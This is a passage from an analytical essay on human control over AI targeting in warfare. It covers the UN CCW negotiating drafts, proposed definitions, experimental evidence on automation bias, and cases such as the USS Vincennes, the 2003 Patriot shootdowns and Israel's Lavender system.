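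These proposals make the drone's classification much more important. If it counted as autonomous, an army could not use it against fighters on foot, or against a lorry that soldiers had borrowed from a farmer. Neither limit applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so an army could avoid both by having an operator give nominal approval. This is the best reason for the definition itself to exclude such approvals.

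### Nominal approval in the UN drafts

A UN draft excluded them for a time. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its members decide by consensus. In 2023 they instructed a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group then worked through successive versions of a "rolling text", led by its Dutch chair.

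*Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) reproduces an early version of the draft, with notes by Article 36, the British organisation that helped to popularise the idea of meaningful human control. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives the draft as it stood in December 2025.

| Subject | July 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once switched on, selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator" | Can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention "in the execution of these tasks" |
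| Approval in name only | The description also covers weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" | No such provision |
| Weapons without human judgement or appropriate control | Prohibited | Human judgement and control is "needed", and states "should" ensure it |
| Automation bias | States should reduce it | States should prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible" |

Under the 2024 wording, the drone over the road could have counted as autonomous if its operator had only a few seconds and nothing else to look at. Article 36 welcomed the sentence as a defence against loopholes and bad-faith readings. But the draft did not define "nominal", so states would still have had to agree on how much thought an operator must give an approval for it to count as real.

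Without that sentence, the drone probably falls outside the description. Its software identifies and selects the lorry on its own, but the description covers only weapons that also engage the target without an operator's intervention, and the drone waits for the operator to press a button. A state could argue that a reflexive button press is not an "intervention", but that would go against the ordinary meaning of the word.

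The scope of the December draft also weakens its clause on automation bias, which applies only to LAWS. Commanders can trust an autonomous weapon too much when they launch it, and supervisors can fail to stop it, but in the standard case of automation bias, a person accepts a bad recommendation. An operator who must approve each nomination is generally not using a LAWS as the draft describes it, and so falls outside the clause. The draft's provisions on understandable interfaces and on training people in a weapon's limitations have the same gap.

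The measures for ensuring human judgement and control also do not cover how long an operator has to consider a nominated target, or whether the operator can see anything besides the software's output. They include limits on a weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements, as well as a way to deactivate it and a human assessment of legal obligations.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) also objected that the December text obliged states to keep judgement and control but did not make clear that a weapon inherently lacking them was forbidden. Human Rights Watch wanted an explicit prohibition and had no strong preference between "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as the name for the standard.

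### From the statement by 42 states to the review conference

In September 2025 Brazil read out a joint statement for 42 states, which called the rolling text at the time a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to move ahead within the CCW. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 such states a year later. Their position was mainly about procedure and didn't commit them to any view on whether an operator's approval of a machine's nomination is a human decision.

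The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a meeting to prepare for the treaty's review conference. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the agreed elements include a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and a requirement of control and human judgement. The order of those words had been discussed during the drafting. According to a United Nations transcript, a Greek delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

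Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute deletions and changes, some of them fundamental. Russia welcomed the report and agreed that human control matters, but held that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of control for itself. On that view, an army could declare a ten-second approval sufficient, and other governments would have no common standard for challenging it.

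The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended on Saturday the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument. Only after the drafting will they decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers such weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a single objection can block it.

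*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from a position sympathetic to a treaty, describes the last night of drafting. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

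The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. Even a binding protocol in 2028 would do little about targets nominated by machines if its scope resembled that of the December 2025 draft. To cover those nominations, states would have to restore something like the "nominal human input" sentence or write separate rules for software that recommends targets.

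### Counting the software as a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande wrote *Defining Autonomy* for CSIS with the Pentagon's 2026 revision in mind. They argue that the software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs many drones at once increasingly determines what the force will strike. In their view, officials mistakenly look for autonomy in the drone or loitering munition instead of in this software.

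In the war in Ukraine, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A single strike by a small drone can require a crew of three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and a commander to decide on the attack. CSIS expects armies to reduce these crews with software that coordinates the drones and eventually makes decisions along the whole kill chain.

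Bondar and Mande would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can choose and attack targets after activation with no more human involvement. The agent could be inside a munition or be the software that commands one. This would close one gap by counting a headquarters program that chose targets and sent drones against them by itself as an autonomous weapon, even if each drone only followed instructions.

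The definition would not cover a program that recommends a target and waits for approval, because it still applies the old test of human intervention, though to a new object. If the program sends an officer a list of lorries and no drone moves until the officer approves one, the program cannot engage anything without further intervention. This is true however fast the list arrives and however rarely the officer refuses.

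CSIS claims more broadly that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". A recommendation can lead to a kill, but so can a weather forecast or a translated telephone call, which CSIS probably did not mean to bring under a weapons directive. To include targeting recommendations without these, the definition needs a further clause, such as one for software that nominates particular people or objects for attack.

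The proposal also differs in purpose from the ICRC's. Bondar and Mande want the United States to field this kind of software sooner, and they warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They see the new definition as a way to bring the software into testing, doctrine and training as armies adopt it. That could still help the officer with the list, because testing the software in exercises would let the Pentagon check how often people catch its mistakes.

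### Legal review of decision-support software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would forbid the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

If the recommending software is part of a weapon, as in the drone over the road, a proper review of the weapon should include it. The law is unsettled on whether the duty to review also covers separate software in a headquarters. Lawyers who think it does can point to the words "means or method", which are broader than "weapon". An army that relies on a program to find its targets has arguably adopted a new method of warfare, whatever it calls the program. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has made a similar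 argument that states should review AI decision-support systems.

The opposing argument is that commanders have always used maps, binoculars and intelligence reports to choose targets, and nobody reviews those as weapons. This is convincing for software that only displays information, but less so for software that proposes a specific target, such as a particular lorry, because a systematic error in that software can misdirect many attacks, much as a faulty guidance system would.

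The December 2025 draft would not have settled the matter, because its legal review provisions cover only LAWS and modifications to them. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) calls for steps such as legal reviews of military AI capabilities in general, a category the State Department has taken to include decision-support systems. It also calls for training that reduces automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not binding.

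Extending the duty would not be enough. A reviewer could find a targeting program lawful because a careful officer could use it lawfully, and never examine whether real officers have time to be careful. To be useful, the review would have to cover the program together with the number of targets it nominates per hour, the information shown on the screen and the orders about refusing a nomination. The review would also have to be repeated when any of these changed much.

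### Measuring control and verifying it between states

The main objection to judging weapons by substantive control is that nobody can see it. An inspector can find out whether a drone needs a button press before it fires, but not whether the person pressing the button is thinking about the decision. This is harder between rival states, because neither will let the other watch its operators at work and each has a reason to describe its own approvals as careful.

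One reply is that the formal test is not much easier to verify. Gubrud pointed out that engineers could quite easily remove the approval step from a nearly autonomous weapon. A foreign inspector who saw the step in place would know little about the software a month later. This weakens the objection as a comparison between the two tests, but it does not make control easier to verify.

A better reply is to measure the conditions for control instead of the operator's state of mind. An army can record how many seconds each operator had to decide, whether they opened a video feed that did not come from the targeting software, how many nominations they handled in an hour, and what happened to operators who refused. Most of Sharkey's conditions for level 1 are of this kind. They depend on how the army organizes the work, not on an operator's mood, and officials can set many of them before the army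 deploys the weapon.

Armies and operators could evade such measures. If a rule required thirty seconds per nomination, an army could disable the button for thirty seconds, but the operator might not use that time to review the nomination. If the rule required some refusals, operators could refuse at random. False nominations planted among the real ones are harder to evade, because an operator has to notice what is wrong with them, but an army would have to run that test on itself and report the results honestly.

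The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a comparable problem. It defines a chemical weapon partly by purpose, since many toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses. Inspectors cannot see a purpose, so the treaty also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with permitted purposes. A treaty on targeting software could use staffing in the same way. If a state declared that two officers carefully considered 1,000 nominations in an eight-hour shift, each officer would have had less than a minute per nomination, even without a break. But staffing records, unlike chemical stockpiles, are easy to falsify, and states would rarely open their targeting centres to inspectors.

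The laws of war also contain standards that no one can verify in advance. A commander must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and other states usually learn how the commander judged this only afterwards, if at all. States have kept the rule anyway, because armies can train people to follow it and courts can sometimes examine a particular attack. A requirement of meaningful control could work similarly, especially if there were a record of what each operator saw.

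These replies support a requirement better than a classification. A government that wants operators to be able to refuse bad nominations can set and test minimum conditions for its own forces without waiting for other states to agree. A treaty that prohibited a weapon whenever operators' approval became a formality would need an agreed threshold and access to evidence that armies keep secret. It would probably be simpler for the treaty to keep classifying the drone as semi-autonomous and apply the important limits, such as those on targeting people, directly to weapons that nominate targets.

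## Do operators follow the machine? Evidence from experiments

Sharkey's objection to single nominations and Royakkers and van Est's argument about enforced decisions both rely on the prediction that operators will usually do what the machine recommends. Researchers can test this by giving people a task, adding right or wrong advice from a machine, and counting how often the advice changes what they do.

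Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied the problem in the 1990s, described automation bias as letting automated cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". Researchers distinguish between errors of commission, such as accepting the software's false mark on a farmer's lorry, and errors of omission, such as missing a vehicle full of civilians that the software had not marked. Cummings later examined the problem in the design of military command interfaces. Much of this older research involved pilots or small American samples, so it is weak evidence of how officers treat AI today.

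People can also trust machines too little, rejecting automated advice that is correct or more reliable than their own judgement. This is called algorithm aversion. It isn't necessarily safer than trusting machines too much, because an operator who dismisses a correct warning about children near the lorry may kill them. But if it is common among operators, the machine's recommendations are not determining their decisions.

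### Advice that people can check

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part in May 2025, with 702 members of the public. The public sample consisted of respondents to a 2022 survey in nine countries who were 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed them which wing taper, wing tips and tail to look for. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. For the first five, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. For the other five, one of the three features was completely hidden.

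After most answers, an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in training, and randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

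The easier rounds with AI advice are the most informative, because participants could have checked the advice against the guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

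The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how persuasive the wrong advice was. They are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI, on only the 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. With about half as many rounds in the denominator, the rates roughly double, to 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

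Even these rates include people whose first answer was already wrong. If the AI recommended the same wrong answer, they had no answer to change. Counting only people who started with the right answer would therefore raise both rates, probably more for the public, who had identified 52 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than guessing, compared with 77 percent for the cadets.

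The apparent finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time is less reliable. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so 45 percent of all rounds is roughly 90 percent of the rounds with correct advice. Many of the participants counted as rejecting that advice had probably already chosen the right answer, so they agreed with the AI by keeping it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore does not establish that people reject good advice more readily than they accept bad advice.

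The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often people changed their answers after advice of any kind. Its descriptive tables give 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, but its discussion of the results gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent, with no explanation. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures, but the percentages themselves are too uncertain to use.

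Still, wrong advice changed fewer than one in five answers even among the public, so participants were far from approving whatever the machine proposed.

Australian researchers found no measurable deference to the machine when cadets could see the target themselves. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues filmed role players in military scenes and showed the clips to 81 officer cadets in August and September 2024. Each cadet used a mouse to aim a remote gun that protected a patrol, under orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In each clip, an unknown person appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips also had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

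Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, but what the person was carrying often did. In one series of clips, cadets were much more likely to decide wrongly about someone with a camera, by shooting a person who posed no threat, than about someone with a rifle. Correct labels did not noticeably prevent these errors.

The experiment resembles the test of keeping the recommendation on the drone's screen the same while changing what the operator sees. The cadets responded to the picture, so the software did not determine their decisions. But the labels only named objects and did not recommend shooting anyone, so they were a weaker influence than a nominated target. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and some may have decided to ignore them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have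 missed a moderate effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the official report on the same experiments, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which operators trust their own eyes.

### Advice that people cannot check

People deferred much more when they had nothing to compare the advice with. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) simulated a drone mission in which participants had to tell enemies from civilians. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each. Every image had a symbol marking it as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had.

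A robot then randomly agreed or disagreed with each participant's identification. Participants could change their identification before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. Participants did not learn during the simulation whether they or the robot had been right.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
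|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Since most first answers were right, the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed, and following it made participants much less accurate. In the second experiment, the participants it contradicted did worse than chance in their final answers.

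Deferring to the robot was more reasonable than these results suggest. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and they could not look at the symbol again. In the second experiment, they also thought the robot was better at the task than they were. In the first experiment, initial confidence averaged 66 among those who kept their answer and 49 among those who gave in.

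The robot's appearance had little influence. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of one. Online, participants changed 65 percent of the identifications that a plain machine contradicted in a text box, compared with 68 percent for an animated humanoid. An army therefore could not expect to prevent deference just by making its software look less human.

It should reassure critics a little that people were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The robot's advice could therefore turn them against an attack more easily than it could lead them to make one.

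Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was nothing like real military targeting, and their participants were not a military sample. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show whether people deferred because the adviser was a machine. In the case of the drone over the road, the operator most like these participants is one who sees only a red symbol on a map. An operator with a clear video of the lorry is more like the Australian cadets.

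Another reason moral advice is difficult to check is that people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians while about 6 million soldiers died to saving all the soldiers while about 4 million civilians died.

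After the cadets had chosen, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their choice. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

This could mean the cadets' moral views changed with the latest advice. But no group reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because the researchers asked again. The second recommendation was also closer to what many had first wanted. Few cadets said they chose out of obedience, and some objected to the source of the advice. One wrote of the robot, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness."

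### Machine advisers and human advisers

Experiments comparing human and machine advisers show little sign that people defer more to machines, which would have strengthened the argument that the machine makes the decision. In Tossell and colleagues' study, the first recommendation influenced 49 percent of cadets when it came from a robot and 48 percent when it came from a human assistant. In the aircraft task, neither the West Point cadets nor the matched public sample switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. The adviser's record mattered more to the cadets, who switched almost twice as often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested.

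Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary reliance on advice, such as a platoon leader's trust in a scout. Unlike a scout's mistake, a flaw in a program can mislead every unit that uses it.

In the largest experiments on military personnel, participants were reluctant to trust the machine. *Black Box Warfare*, which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July 2026, used a close replica of a real AI system for recommending targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), its two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

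In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when a human intelligence officer recommended them than when the software did. The difference disappeared once participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

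The result is important because the participants were military personnel and the software resembled a system in actual use. It is evidence against the assumption that soldiers find a computer's recommendation especially hard to resist. But participants who approved fewer strikes on a machine's recommendation than on an officer's could still have approved most of them. Greater caution about a machine also may not be a mistake. It is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the rejected recommendations were correct, or at least more reliable than people's own judgement.

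Explanations also need testing. In the Israeli study, they reduced aversion and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But a detailed explanation of a wrong nomination could make an operator more likely to approve it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti favoured designs that make people examine and independently verify the advice.

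### Experience with AI and military training

People who know a little about AI may rely on it more than those who know nothing or a lot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn found this pattern in a survey of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. All did the aircraft task. The West Point study later took its public sample from this survey.

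Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. Their model predicted that people with the lowest scores would change their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with moderate scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

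The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small, and relatively few people had high scores, with three quarters below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1. Horowitz and Kahn also counted switches to right and wrong answers together, so a higher switching rate need not mean worse judgement. Someone who switches 25 percent of the time may be correcting more mistakes than someone who switches 16 percent.

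The average switching rate in this survey, 23 percent, is not directly comparable with the 58 and 67 percent in Holbrook's experiments, because Holbrook's figures cover only disagreements, while Horowitz and Kahn's includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. The adviser's recommendations were right or wrong at random, so they would have contradicted the participant about half the time. If nearly all the switches came in those rounds, people switched in up to about 46 percent of disagreements. The public in the aircraft task was therefore much less independent than the 23 percent rate makes it seem.

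The West Point cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about working with AI, which all cadets there receive, make them better at judging when to trust it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. West Point also selects its students, and the cadets were much better at the aircraft task before they received any advice. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, by which time many more people had used AI.

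The regression gives a further reason for doubt, because AI background and practice scores had no significant effect once it allowed for whether someone was a cadet. Something about the cadets evidently mattered, but it may not have been their knowledge of AI. A better test would assign similar soldiers at random to different courses and then give all of them the same false nominations.

### Time, workload and order

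Time pressure probably makes people rely on advice more, though these experiments don't isolate its effect. In the nine-country survey, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had shorter time limits, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so any of these could explain the increase. Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over the returning image and still gave way more often than not, so extra time does not help much if there is nothing to examine.

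Workload could matter more in a headquarters than in any of these studies, where participants judged ten or twelve cases and had no other duties. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. An officer who examines the first few targets carefully may not do the same with the fiftieth. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show when attention begins to fail.

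A very accurate machine can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. In the aircraft and robot experiments, the advice was right or wrong at random. A drone whose nominations are right 99 times in 100 would give its operator much better reasons to trust it and much less practice at catching its mistakes. These experiments may therefore underestimate how often people would miss a rare mistake, even if trusting such a machine is sensible most of the time.

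Participants may also seem more independent than real operators because, in the aircraft and robot experiments, they committed to an answer before hearing the advice. The operator of the drone over the road sees the lorry already marked as hostile and may never form a separate opinion. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues' own results show that answering first is not enough, since most people still abandoned their answers.

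An army could combine the two precautions by showing the operator an unmarked video of the lorry and asking what it shows before revealing the software's identification. The operator would then have an opinion and some evidence for it. There might not be time for this if the target is moving fast, and it would not work if the operator looked at that lorry only because the software had flagged it.

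### What the experiments leave out

Nobody's life depended on any of these decisions, which could bias the results in either direction. People might take more care over a real killing, or they might be more eager to let a machine share the responsibility. Most of the military studies used cadets, who had never commanded troops in war. The main exception is the Israeli study, which used serving personnel. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers.

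The aircraft experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only when they received advice. With targeting software, these errors could be the more serious ones. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that when institutions value speed and volume over deliberation, AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice. An officer might reject every bad nomination on a list and still never learn of a better target, or of a reason not to attack at all, because the software left it out. To study this, researchers would have to leave important information off the list but make it available elsewhere, then record which participants look for it.

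Participants also faced no consequences for refusing the advice. None had to explain a refusal to a superior, and no comrades would die if they let a real enemy go. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about operators under the kind of pressure that makes Royakkers and van Est's argument most plausible. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who followed such a procedure would approve the same bad targets without showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

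There is also little experimental evidence on how operators respond to machines that block a choice. Faas and colleagues' experiment with a delivery drone restricted what people could do, but measured mainly how responsible they felt. None of the targeting experiments included an ethical governor, so they cannot show whether operators treat a working trigger as proof that an attack is lawful. Researchers could test this by giving half the operators a simulated weapon with a governor and the other half the same weapon without one. Both groups would see a civilian whom the governor's rules failed to protect, and the researchers would compare how many people in each group fired.

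## What happened with systems used in war

Evidence from real attacks is less complete than evidence from experiments, but investigators, reporters or former officers have described four cases in some detail: an American cruiser in 1988, American air defence batteries in 2003, Israeli targeting software in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system turned radar signals into tracks and displayed them to the crew. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on the airliner.

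Writers on military robots often blame the crew's trust in the computer. In *Wired for War* (2009), P. W. Singer writes that an icon made the airliner look like an F-14 fighter and that nobody in the crew was willing to challenge it. Royakkers and van Est also see the case as a sign that automation can rush people. Kahn and colleagues take the opposite view. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output in favour of their own wrong judgement, which would make it a case of algorithm aversion.

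The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's data tapes that the airliner was climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards them, and one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought this operator had probably picked up a signal from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, so the F-14 identification seems to have started with a person rather than the software.

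But Kahn and colleagues also go too far, because Aegis had the right data but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Its large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Some of the crew seem to have misread or misreported the output rather than rejected it. Someone did say that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged the remark.

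Aegis did not recommend an attack, and Rogers was free to hold fire. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to shoot. The gun battle, the approaching aircraft and the Navy's recent history account for most of that time pressure. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors, and captains knew they were not expected to wait for the first shot. Yet the captain of USS Sides, another American ship nearby, followed the same airliner and concluded it was no threat.

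The tapes make this the best documented of the four cases, at least for the airliner's flight. The Navy was less open about its own ship, and in a 1992 investigation Newsweek accused it of concealing that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigators, including Newsweek's, blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew.

### Patriot, 2003

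In 2003, the Patriot missile system recommended targets to its crews. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. Because of the way the Tornado was flying, the software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado had also failed to respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft.

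The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They could have held fire, but they believed a missile was coming straight at them. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had little to check the classification against.

According to the board, the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The software's criteria were also too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world. Tighter criteria based on Iraq's known weapons would have excluded more friendly aircraft. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

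On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A false track of a ballistic missile appeared, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Nobody had accepted a recommendation to attack that target. The crew apparently had not realised that the system no longer needed their approval.

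The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and released a short summary in 2005. It found that the system had operated largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust the software, an approach that suits heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot units engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Operators should be much more sceptical of an alarm in those conditions than during a mass attack.

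The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootings, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this would work only if the army also stopped training crews mainly through fixed drills.

The Tornado shootdown is the clearest of the four cases of operators deferring to a machine, and both official inquiries cite trust in the software. It is harder to call this automation bias in the usual sense, because the crew trusted the machine only about as much as the army had taught them to.

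### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army has used decision-support systems that recommend far more targets than its analysts could find unaided. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender searches intelligence databases and estimates how likely individuals are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

Most of the public detail about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The army had reportedly examined a sample and found that about 10 percent of the markings were wrong. If that rate held for the full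 list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

Analysts could in principle refuse a target, but Abraham's sources said the army had given general approval for using Lavender's lists and did not require analysts to examine the underlying data. One source described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

The army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. That may describe the directives accurately, but it doesn't establish how long analysts spent on each target or how often they rejected one.

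Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin. They mention this only in a footnote and don't set out the evidence against Abraham's sources.

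A program like Lavender gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it marks someone as a suspected militant. Lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker. An analyst who sees only that Lavender has marked someone may not know whether the score was far above the threshold or just over it.

Abraham's sources also described changes to this threshold, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The officers may have spent only seconds on many targets because commanders had decided that a mark from Lavender was good enough.

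Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a single strike, far more than in most earlier Israeli campaigns. An analyst with 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds might have rejected more of the people Lavender had wrongly marked, but the rules would still have allowed the analyst to approve a strike on a genuine low-ranking fighter at home with his family.

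Even less is public about Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, compared with about 50 a year in the past. The army has said that a person makes a separate identification, which should match the machine's recommendation. It has not published how long this takes or how often the two disagree. In the Gaza record, anonymous testimony conflicts with a general denial. The record establishes that these programs influenced targeting, but not how often an analyst merely approved their output.

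### Maven and the pace of the war with Iran

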